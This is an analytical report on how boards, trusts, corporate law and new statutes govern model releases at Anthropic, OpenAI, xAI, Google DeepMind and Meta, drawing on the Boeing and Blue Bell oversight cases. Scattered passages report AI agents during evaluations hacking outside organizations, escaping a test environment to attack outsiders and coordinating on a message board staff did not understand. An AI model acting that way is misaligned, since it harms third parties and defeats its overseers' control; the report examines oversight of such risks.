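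Other decisions concerned testing and training. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude had hacked three outside organizations, and staff discovered the hacks by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. In a post on August 31, the company said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Directors who oversee only launches would have had no part in either decision, although the harm occurred during tests.

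Amodei announced another delay on November 30, eleven days after the listing. He said Anthropic had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic was moving more than 100 of its roughly 5,300 employees (about 2%) to safety work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Mathur also reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

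It is less clear whether Anthropic also stopped releasing models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press article published by WPXI, mentions only the delay in training. The difference affects any count of how often the company has withheld a finished product, because a training delay postpones a future model but doesn't require managers to turn away customers waiting for one that is ready.

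Six weeks is short compared with the safety problems Anthropic wants to solve, but Amodei called it substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, Anthropic risked roughly a tenth to a quarter of its lead over Chinese developers.

The company's shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that unconfirmed rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. It still weakens the assumption that a listed company's share price must fall whenever the company delays a release.

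News reports by Nolan, WPXI and Scripps News present the November delay as a company decision that Amodei announced. None mentions a board vote or any involvement by the trust. Directors may well have discussed it, since postponing the next model by six weeks is a major business decision. But because Amodei was willing to delay the model, the decision doesn't show whether the people who are supposed to overrule him would do so if he wanted to train or release a model and they did not.

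### Promises to the public and warnings to investors

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Hindustan Times also quotes him as saying that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The promise is broader than the RSP because it contains no exception for cases where a competitor has already released a similar model.

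The prospectus had given investors a different impression a few weeks earlier. Writing on thezvi, Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down alone, because it thought other forms of pacing were useful only if the whole industry joined in. He also finds that the business plan centers on using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Amodei now wants the law to limit this process, known as recursive self-improvement.

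By the end of November, Anthropic had gone further than Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus suggests. It delayed its next model without waiting for competitors and began a trial of a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days when the new model is significantly more powerful. Anthropic's trial wait is at most a quarter as long, which is consistent with a company that will accept short delays alone but wants its rivals to share the longer ones.

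None of these statements requires the directors to delay a model. Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary. The safe harbor for PBC directors covers them whether they delay a release or approve it, and Anthropic has no counterpart to OpenAI's mission-only clause. A director who thought Amodei's promise too expensive could lawfully vote against keeping it.

Investors can also sue a listed company over false or misleading statements, but they would have trouble proving that Amodei's promise about future conduct was false when he made it, especially since he left the company to judge how much time is "necessary". California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, and Anthropic meets that requirement with a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. As at OpenAI, the state's clearest power therefore applies to a document other than the company's best-known safety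 policy.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he believes AI can be developed safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The people who would have to change their minds have staked their careers and most of their wealth on that belief. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China, and he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. If he is right, Anthropic could in good faith release a dangerous model while keeping every promise it has made.

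### What embedded evaluators could tell directors

A board that wants to question such beliefs needs information from someone other than the managers who hold them. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to one such source, independent evaluators who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, their tasks are to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished products and how the company trains its models. Verifying safety commitments is the only one of these tasks that none of OpenAI's four outside assessors has.

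By late November the evaluators had started work. Separately, METR had published a study for which Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they attributed much of the acceleration to AI. Directors deciding whether 14 days is a long enough wait would need this kind of estimate, and they now have one from outside Anthropic's management.

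How useful the evaluators are to the board will depend on whom they report to. If their findings go first to the executives who run the RSP, directors may get a summary after a launch. If evaluators can contact the board and the trust directly, a warning about a test result or a skipped safeguard could arrive while four directors still have time to vote. The trust has a general right to request information from Anthropic, so it could ask for this arrangement without a new law.

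The commitment is voluntary, like the pledge that Anthropic withdrew in February, and the evaluators cannot stop a release. Amodei's proposed legislation would require such access. It would also let regulators block the training, internal use or commercial release of a model whose risks they considered unacceptable, even if Anthropic's executives, directors and trustees all agreed to go ahead.

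## xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: control without a binding purpose

xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also build frontier models, but no foundation or trust can overrule their owners. xAI had a public purpose in its charter and removed it. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for legal independence, while Meta has always been an ordinary company. If the structures at OpenAI and Anthropic make developers more cautious, these three companies should be less willing to hold a model back.

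### The purpose that xAI deleted

Elon Musk's xAI started as an ordinary company. *Filing History* (2023), from SilverFlume, Nevada's online business register, lists standard for-profit articles dated March 9, 2023, and no amendment up to April 14. Later that year xAI became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from advanced AI, dates the change to April, but International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* refers to a filing in late November.

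xAI's stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups*. Most of those words come straight from Nevada's statute, which gives every benefit corporation the same general purpose. They don't mention AI or safety.

The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* is in some ways stricter than Delaware's PBC law. Directors must consider how their decisions affect workers, customers, society and the environment as well as shareholders, though they don't have to rank these interests. Every year the company must assess itself against an outside organization's standard and post a report on its website. In the report, the directors must say whether they think the company failed to pursue its purpose. Any director, or any shareholder with 2% of a class of shares, can sue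 over such a failure.

xAI gave up this status in May 2024 without drawing attention to the change, and more than a year passed before it became widely known.

| Date | xAI's legal status | What outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|
| April or November 2023 | Becomes a benefit corporation | News outlets report the change in late December |
| May 2024 | Becomes an ordinary company again | Nothing |
| November 2024 | Ordinary company | xAI calls itself a "Nevada benefit corporation" in its lawsuit against OpenAI |
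| May 2025 | Ordinary company | xAI claims benefit status in court again |
| August 2025 | Ordinary company | News of the 2024 change comes out |

xAI's lawyers may simply have reused an old description, but they did so in a dispute over whether OpenAI had abandoned its own public purpose. Journalists made the same mistake. In May 2025 Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen to be public benefit corporations. Nevada's register is open to anyone, so a reader who checked it could have known better. Few people look up the legal status of a company that has already told them what it is.

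The status ended soon after xAI's first annual report would have been due. If the company's financial year matched the calendar year, the normal deadline was the end of April 2024. The Future of Life Institute cites the reporting duty but mentions no report from xAI.

Musk needed shareholder approval to delete xAI's purpose. Nevada requires two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares, including classes that normally have no vote, whereas Delaware's default is a simple majority. If xAI followed the law, its other investors either agreed to the deletion or held too little of any class to block it. They had little reason to object, since the purpose obliged directors to consider people other than investors. Nobody outside xAI had a right to be consulted or notified, whereas OpenAI's foundation must notify California's attorney general before it agrees to weaken its special stock.

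Giving up benefit corporation status may have made little difference to xAI's models. Even as a benefit corporation, xAI could release a dangerous model once its directors had considered the effects on society, and the statute ruled out money damages for failing to produce a public benefit. The change mainly removed the yearly report and the right to sue, after thirteen months at most. But a director worried about a release would have found both useful.

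### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI later merged with X, Musk's social network, and then became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, which listed on Nasdaq in June 2026. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) describes the parent as a Texas corporation, so Texas law now sets the duties of the directors at the top. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX's mission is to make life multiplanetary, to understand the universe and to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". A director could read AI safety into this, but the mission does not mention it.

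Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before the listing. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, he chooses a majority of the directors as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, and the rest as long as he holds most of the votes in both classes combined. He is also chief executive, chief technical officer and chair.

If xAI's staff find a serious danger in the next version of its chatbot, Grok, they need to convince Musk. Directors who tried to stop a launch against his wishes could lose their seats, and public stockholders cannot protect them. SpaceX lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its AI division was among those losing money, so investors might well press for an early release, but Musk's votes would let him delay it anyway. Anthropic's founders also hold special votes, but seven people share them and a trust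 elects most of the board.

### DeepMind's failed search for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London research lab, in 2014. The sale came with an ethics board, whose members DeepMind declined to name, and a promise about how Google would use the technology. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the lab's co-founder, reports that researcher Alex Turner resigned after failing to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. According to the commentary, Hassabis had sold the company on condition that something like this would not happen, but founders who work for the buyer are badly placed to enforce a condition of the sale.

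DeepMind's managers also wanted a separate legal structure. They had negotiated with Google for years, arguing that their research was too sensitive for ordinary corporate control, according to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report summarized in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. In late April DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks. The Journal presented this as part of a wider effort by large technology companies to increase their control over AI research.

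Google had little reason to grant DeepMind independence, since it already owned the company and an independent board might one day have kept a valuable model from it. OpenAI's founders set up their nonprofit before they had investors, and Anthropic's founders added their trust while they still controlled the company. DeepMind's founders asked for independence only after selling the company, when about the only pressure they could apply was a threat to leave.

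In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. The merger turned a lab that had wanted to be separate from Google's business into the source of Google's main AI products.

Google's technical reports on its Gemini models describe an internal Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews safety results and informs release decisions. The council can advise against a launch, but its members work for the company that wants to launch the model. Company law leaves the final decision to Google's managers and the board of its parent, Alphabet.

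Google DeepMind's line of command became shorter in August 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Hassabis gave up daily management to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change" and that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". Pichai wrote, "We have to accelerate all this work". Hassabis may still have great influence over both men, but Axios mentions no power over releases in his new role.

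Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He told the New York Times that it might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". After 27 years at Google, Dean evidently thought the new company would give him freedom he lacked there. But Google will invest in Discovery Loop and supply its cloud computing, so the startup may come to depend on Google much as OpenAI depended on Microsoft in 2023.

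Hassabis has proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body inside the US government, modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. He is seeking the kind of outside check that DeepMind never obtained within Google.

### Whether directors must count harm to others

Meta and Alphabet are ordinary Delaware corporations, whose directors serve the stockholders' financial interest. James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, tried to use that duty to protect everyone else by suing Meta's directors, including founder and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, over harm from the company's social networks.

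McRitchie argued that most of Meta's public stockholders are institutions that own shares in hundreds of companies, so their returns depend more on the whole economy than on Meta. He concluded that directors who owe a duty to "stockholders" must not enrich Meta in ways that cost the economy more than Meta gains. He also argued that Zuckerberg and the other directors had a conflict of interest because much of their wealth was in Meta's stock, so they should have to prove in court that their decisions were fair.

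A hypothetical AI model might earn Meta $1 billion and cost other companies $3 billion through fraud and cyberattacks. A pension fund that owned 0.1% of every company would gain $1 million from its Meta shares and lose $3 million on the others. Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of Meta's equity at the time of the lawsuit, so he would gain $136 million, and he would lose nothing if he owned no other shares. Under McRitchie's theory, the directors would have to withhold the model.

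The actual complaint relied on internal documents a whistleblower had disclosed. It alleged, for instance, that Meta's own research found Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls, and that the company took no action because it needed young users. It also contrasted the $5 billion Meta had cited as safety spending with the $44 billion it spent on stock buybacks in 2021. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage assumes such allegations are true.

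In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) dismissed the suit anyway. He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company, whatever else those investors own. American courts had taken this approach since the early nineteenth century, and several Delaware Supreme Court decisions rested on it, so he could not adopt another rule.

Laster also doubted that McRitchie's rule would achieve its aim. He cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that investors with shares in competing companies can gain when those companies produce less and charge more. Investors who own stakes in several AI developers might welcome a slower race between them, but also higher prices. Another gap in the theory matters more for safety. It counts harm to people only when the harm lowers the value of other companies, and a model could badly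 injure many people without moving the stock market.

Laster called harm to outsiders "a serious concern" but considered state corporate law "a poor vehicle" for dealing with it. If Delaware tried to regulate the world's companies through directors' duties, companies that disliked the result could incorporate elsewhere. xAI chose Nevada and SpaceX chose Texas, which suggests that he was right.

In the example, Meta's directors may therefore consider the $3 billion loss only to the extent that it could cost Meta money through lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. If they expect Meta to bear $200 million of it, they would still expect the release to earn an $800 million profit. The business judgment rule would still let them delay the release, but nothing obliges them to count the remaining $2.8 billion.

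Legislation would constrain Delaware directors even if the fine were smaller than the gain, because they may not knowingly break the law for profit. Suppose a statute prohibited the release and set a fine of $1 million. Directors who chose to pay the fine and collect the $1 billion would breach their duty of loyalty, and stockholders could sue them. Under Laster's ruling, then, protecting outsiders is left to legislators, but company law helps enforce the rules they make.

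He also noted that founders can write a different duty into a charter. Meta's stockholders could add such a duty only with Zuckerberg's agreement, because his shares carry ten votes each and give him a majority of the votes.

Laster relied heavily on Leo Strine, who had argued as a judge that governments should regulate harm to outsiders directly. Laster acknowledged in a footnote that Strine had become more sympathetic to reforming company law since leaving the bench. Strine now thinks corporations use their power to weaken regulation, and he wants more of them to become public benefit corporations. The main question dividing them is whether governments can regulate powerful companies effectively. Laster's division of labor makes sense if they can, but if companies can block the rules, ordinary directors have no duty to provide the missing protection.

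### Do purpose-bound developers hold back more?

Meta says it delayed one of its Muse models in 2026 over safety. If so, a developer can postpone a release without a public purpose, a trust or a foundation, as long as its decision-maker wants to wait and nobody can outvote them. Zuckerberg is well placed to delay a release because investors who lose money from it cannot remove him. But he could also overrule a board that wanted to wait.

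Meta's statement is weak evidence of how cautious the company is, because it comes from the company and "safety" can cover anything from a dangerous capability to a product that might embarrass Meta. The same reservations apply to the delays OpenAI and Anthropic announced, although Kolter described OpenAI's under oath.

xAI's record looks worse on a different measure. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a public safety report and published one only in August, so customers were using the model for weeks before outsiders could read the company's assessment. xAI is also fighting a California law that requires developers to post a summary of their training data. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a federal court refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and the dispute has reached the appeals court. That law concerns data and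 not safety tests, and a company can have commercial reasons for keeping its data secret. Still, xAI's reluctance to disclose seems to go beyond one late report.

Meta and xAI each have a single controlling owner and no binding public purpose, but from the little that is known, they seem to have behaved differently. The comparison is uneven because a company can delay a model without publishing anything about it, or publish a full report on time and release the model anyway. Still, it suggests that without a binding purpose, much depends on one person's views.

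Counting delays would not settle the matter either, because a delay may have causes other than caution. In August 2026 Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, and some people at the company told Axios that low morale was partly to blame. OpenAI and Anthropic held back models that year, and both also had incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. The withheld models and the break-ins are public largely because the two companies disclosed them, so a secretive developer could look safer than it is.

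Five companies are too few to separate the effect of a legal structure from the effects of their other differences. Anthropic's founders set up a trust because they already worried about AI, so they might have delayed models even without the trust. Studies of Danish foundations have the same problem, but they cover hundreds of firms. Among AI companies, xAI is the closest example of one that gave up a purpose, but it did so when it was about a year old, too early to have much of a record for comparison.

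The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is one attempt to compare developers systematically. The institute collects public information on a set of indicators, and outside experts use it to grade the companies. The governance indicator briefly describes each company's legal structure and is not scored separately. The edition that followed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring covers eight developers. It describes the Anthropic trust and the OpenAI Foundation at some length, but gives little information about Google DeepMind and Meta beyond their for-profit status.

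Such descriptions can be wrong, which leaves the experts grading from false information. The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index still listed xAI as a benefit corporation, more than a year after it had stopped being one. The entry also stated that Nevada's attorney general could sue a benefit corporation that strayed from its mission. Nevada's statute allows such suits only by the company itself, its directors, holders of large enough stakes in the company or its parent, and anyone the company's own documents authorize. Readers would have wrongly concluded that xAI had a safeguard Delaware companies lacked. The next edition corrected xAI's status and set out the history.

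Even accurate entries would omit much of what matters for a release. The later edition records that OpenAI's foundation controls the company and that its safety committee oversees the whole business, but omits the clause that puts the mission first on safety questions. It also omits Zuckerberg's voting majority at Meta. An indicator of release oversight would record who at each company can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes, and whether they have ever done so.

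## The Boeing case and what a board must do before a model release

Delaware law requires the directors of both Meta and Anthropic to watch for signs of serious trouble at their company, even though only Anthropic's directors have a public purpose to serve. Lawyers call this oversight duty the Caremark duty, after the 1996 case that established it. Judges developed it in cases about medical referrals and the safety of ice cream and airliners, and none appears to have applied it to an AI model yet.

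### From medical referrals to ice cream

Federal agencies spent four years investigating Caremark International, a health-care company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for sending it patients. The company paid about $250 million to end the matter, and stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent it. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Chancellor Allen (1996) approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. He thought the claims were weak because the directors appeared to have followed procedures to keep themselves informed. But he wrote that a board must try in good faith to set up a system that brings it information about whether the company obeys the law, rather than trust employees until something makes it suspicious.

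In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court stated the duty more precisely. Directors breach it if they make no attempt to set up a system for monitoring and reporting, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. The court also classed the breach as disloyalty, so a charter cannot shield directors from damages for it.

Until 2019, stockholders rarely got past the first stage of an oversight suit. That year the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which concerned Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest ice-cream makers in the United States. In early 2015 an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, forced Blue Bell to recall all its products, shut all its plants and lay off more than a third of its workforce. Three people died, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*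 (2019). Tests had been finding listeria in the company's facilities since 2013, but the stockholders found no regular discussion of food safety in the board's minutes from before the outbreak.

Blue Bell's directors argued that the company had complied with federal food-safety rules. The court did not accept this as evidence of board oversight. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* explains that managers ordinarily handle routine regulatory requirements, so compliance doesn't show that directors were monitoring the company. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so contamination could ruin the company. If a board makes no effort to learn about a risk that central, a judge may infer that the board acted in bad faith.

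### What Boeing's directors did not hear

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS had forced the plane's nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. Regulators grounded the model worldwide.

Two public pension funds, from New York and Colorado, led a derivative suit against the directors. They first used their right to inspect the company's records, which the MPower stockholders failed to do, and received hundreds of thousands of pages. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling, let their claim go ahead. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true, and no trial tested them.

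On those facts, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety. Its audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk and legal compliance. The full board did not regularly set aside time for safety, and when it discussed the 737 MAX, it mostly discussed production and sales. Managers had no instructions to report on safety, so the directors heard about it only when the chief executive chose to mention it, usually with good news. Employees had no reliable way to bring safety complaints to the board, and managers did not pass on warnings they had received. Federal regulators had certified the plane, but that did not prove the board had overseen safety, just as Blue Bell's compliance with food rules had not proved oversight by its board.

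These gaps alone were enough to support the claim that the board had no real system. Zurn also held that the first crash was a warning the directors had ignored. They did not meet about it for more than three weeks, and then only on an optional call. They accepted the chief executive's assurances that the plane was safe and treated press reports about MCAS largely as a publicity problem. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, they postponed an internal investigation.

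The stockholders also had to show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Zurn found support for this in the lead director's later claims to journalists that the response to the first crash had been prompt and thorough. Company records contradicted those claims, and the lead director's false account of a safety review presumably reflected knowledge that there should have been one.

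Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, place the ruling in a series of cases in which Delaware judges found that independent directors might be personally liable after a product-safety disaster. The quality of the records often decided these cases. Because Boeing had handed over so many documents, Zurn could infer that a safety discussion missing from them had never taken place. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) therefore advises boards to document their safety work in a form they can show to stockholders.

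### A settlement that insurers paid

The parties settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, and Zurn approved the settlement in February 2022. It was the largest derivative settlement in the history of the Court of Chancery, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that brought the case.

The directors admitted no wrongdoing, and their insurers paid all of this money, with up to $29.7 million going to the stockholders' lawyers and the rest to Boeing, Carrier Management (2021) reported. Boeing, which had built the planes, therefore received at least $207.8 million, and the victims' families had to bring their own claims.

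Boeing also agreed to change how its board learns about safety. Its chief aerospace safety officer and chief compliance officer must now report to a board committee on aerospace safety. The company promised to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, to keep at least three such directors, and to publish annual reports on its safety improvements. It also separated the roles of chief executive and board chair in its bylaws. For at least five years, an ombudsperson would hear concerns from employees who do certification work for the federal regulator.

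Boeing's later record is a reason not to expect too much from such reforms. In January 2024, more than four years after the new committee began work, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, though nobody died. Investigators concluded that the plane had left Boeing's factory without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. Even with a good reporting system, directors may not learn about a fault on the factory floor, or may learn about it and fail to correct it.

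### Why most oversight suits fail

Judges have long described an oversight claim as possibly the hardest in company law for a plaintiff to win. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* traces this to two requirements. The plaintiff must show that directors acted in bad faith, meaning they knowingly and intentionally neglected their duty. The claim is also derivative, which means it belongs to the company, so a stockholder must normally ask the board to bring it. The stockholder can skip this step only by showing that at least half the directors could not judge the request fairly, for instance because they face a serious risk of liability themselves. Plaintiffs must do all this before they can question anyone under oath, so they rely heavily on company records.

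A board that tries to oversee a risk but does it badly usually wins in court. Hackers working for a foreign government, widely believed to be Russia's, hid malicious code in software from SolarWinds, and as many as 18,000 customers downloaded it in 2020. Stockholders sued and showed that SolarWinds' directors had assigned cybersecurity to committees but received no report on it for more than two years. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock thought the oversight was poor, but he dismissed the case in 2022 because the committees existed and the plaintiffs had not shown bad faith.

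Glasscock also stressed that the directors had not let SolarWinds break any law. Delaware judges are much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring illegal conduct than for misjudging a business risk, because companies earn money by taking business risks. Blue Bell and Boeing both operated under detailed safety regulation. AI developers had no comparable rules for most of the time they have been building frontier models.

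The Harvard forum also reports that courts have become more receptive to oversight claims in recent years, and that the duty extends to officers. Officers must report warning signs upward, especially those within their own area of responsibility, and possibly those outside it if they are flagrant enough. At an AI developer, a head of safety or research who kept quiet about an alarming test result could therefore be liable even if the directors were not.

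### Safety tests as warnings

Directors of OpenAI or Anthropic could hardly deny that model safety is a central risk. Models are nearly everything these companies sell, as ice cream was for Blue Bell, and their leaders have described the danger in public. In 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance of a disastrous outcome from AI at 25% (cited in CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*). Anthropic warned in a securities filing on November 10, 2026 that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). Meta and Alphabet earn most of their revenue from advertising, so their directors could argue that AI models are only one product among many. That argument weakens as they spend more on AI.

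Boeing's gaps and the remedies in the settlement have fairly direct counterparts at an AI developer:

| Boeing before the crashes | What Boeing has now | Counterpart at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| No board committee for airplane safety | An aerospace safety committee | A board committee responsible for model safety |
| Safety reports when managers chose to give them | Mandatory reports from the chief safety and compliance officers | Test results and incident reports that go to the committee on a fixed schedule and before every major release |
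| No dependable channel for employees' warnings | An ombudsperson for staff who do certification work | A way for researchers to reach directors about training and internal use as well as releases |
| No commitment to a minimum number of safety experts | At least three directors with relevant experience | Directors who can question how staff designed a test |

A test result is harder to interpret than a crash. Anthropic has admitted that its tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and directors do not act in bad faith when they accept a reasonable interpretation of unclear evidence. The clearest warnings would be a result above a threshold in the company's own safety framework, a safety team's written advice against a release, or an incident in which a model has already done harm. A board that received one of these warnings and did nothing would resemble Boeing's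 board after the first crash.

Directors may be liable even when warnings never reached them, but only if they made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting such warnings to the board. No public evidence shows that any OpenAI director knew of the warnings before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that received safety briefings, and it had a published framework. That is more than Boeing had and at least as much as SolarWinds had, so a claim that the board had no system would probably fail.

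OpenAI's directors have known since July 2026 that the company's agents can escape a test environment and attack outsiders, so the attack now counts as a warning. OpenAI has since paused training, added monitoring and held back a model. Stockholders would have to prove that the directors knowingly did too little, and the pauses are evidence against that, although critics can fairly call the measures inadequate.

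### Laws that give directors something to enforce

New AI laws could make oversight suits easier to bring, because they turn some safety failures into breaches of law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows a year later. In Europe, a code of practice shows developers of the most capable models how they can comply with the EU's AI Act. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, has no legal force at all. Only a few parts of each matter to a board:

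| Measure | What concerns boards, frameworks or auditors | Force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework that the developer must follow; a summary of employees' anonymous warnings for officers and directors every quarter | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which the attorney general seeks in court | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework; reports of safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | Penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
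| EU code of practice | A safety framework; responsibility for risk oversight at board level; internal or outside checks on whether controls work | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding and carries fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue | Published July 2025; the European Commission's power to fine began in August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary | Signed September 29, 2026 |

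The quarterly summary under SB 53 is the closest of these to the channel Boeing lacked. But it depends on an employee deciding to file a report, and OpenAI's staff did not understand what their agents' message board meant when they first saw it. Because the summary is only quarterly, an employee's warning in early May could also lawfully have reached the directors in late July, after the attack.

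SB 53 affects directors most through the framework. A developer faces penalties for breaking its own framework, as Not For Private Gain notes of OpenAI, so the company's promises become legal obligations while the framework is in effect. If a framework requires certain safeguards before the release of a model with severe cyber capabilities, directors who knowingly approve the release without them let the company break the law for profit. That gives stockholders a much stronger claim than a complaint that the directors took too much risk.

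The weakness of this arrangement is that developers decide how much to promise. SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Directors who want to release a model could first vote to weaken the rule that blocks it. The record of that vote could embarrass them, and a judge might consider it, but they would no longer be breaking their own framework. A vague framework also carries less legal risk for a developer than a precise one.

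Breaking a promise in the White House Accord is not illegal, so it would not strengthen a suit in the same way. But the Associated Press reports that the accord covers an external auditor and a board committee. If a company sets these up, directors will receive the auditor's findings in writing, and plaintiffs in oversight suits look for written findings that directors ignored.

### One release at three companies

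A developer has finished a model, and its tests suggest that the model can break into well-defended computer networks with little human help. The safety staff want three months to build better safeguards. The delay would cost $5 billion in profit, and management wants to release the model now.

Suppose the staff also estimate a 10% chance that, without the safeguards, criminals will use the model for attacks that cause $100 billion of damage. The company would bear $20 billion of that through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. The expected damage is therefore $10 billion, of which the company's share is $2 billion. Nobody could estimate these figures so exactly, but they illustrate which losses each board may count.

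At an ordinary company, the directors compare the company's $2 billion expected loss from an attack with the $5 billion it gains by releasing immediately. Immediate release leaves stockholders $3 billion better off on average, but the world as a whole worse off. The directors may still choose to wait. If they think the staff have underestimated the danger and the true chance of an attack is above 25%, the company's own expected loss exceeds $5 billion, and waiting is more profitable. The business judgment rule protects them whether they release or wait. But they may not wait solely because they care about the $8 billion expected loss to others and record that as their reason.

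Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may give that reason. They can weigh all $10 billion of expected damage against the stockholders' $5 billion and decide to wait. They can also decide to release, perhaps because the model will help companies repair their networks before criminals get a similar model. The PBC statute's safe harbor covers both decisions.

Under OpenAI's mission-only clause, the directors may not count the $5 billion as a loss to stockholders. They may consider only whether releasing the model now or in three months is better for humanity. They can still use the argument about repairing networks, but they would need evidence for it. A good record would include, for instance, the reason the company could not give the model to network defenders first and to everyone else three months later.

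| | Ordinary company | PBC | Company under the mission-only clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors may weigh | Profit, and harm to others as far as it costs the company | Profit, harm to others and the public benefit | The mission |
| The record they need | The test report and an estimate of the company's legal and commercial risk | The same, and how they weighed each interest | The test report and reasons that concern the mission, with no reliance on lost sales |
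| Who could sue | Any stockholder, for the company | Any stockholder over oversight or illegality; for the balance, holders of 2%, or of $2 million in a listed company if that is less | Possibly stockholders; California's attorney general, under the memorandum with OpenAI |
| What a court would ask | Were the directors informed, honest and free of conflicts? | The same, and could any sensible person have approved? | Did they consider anything besides the mission? |

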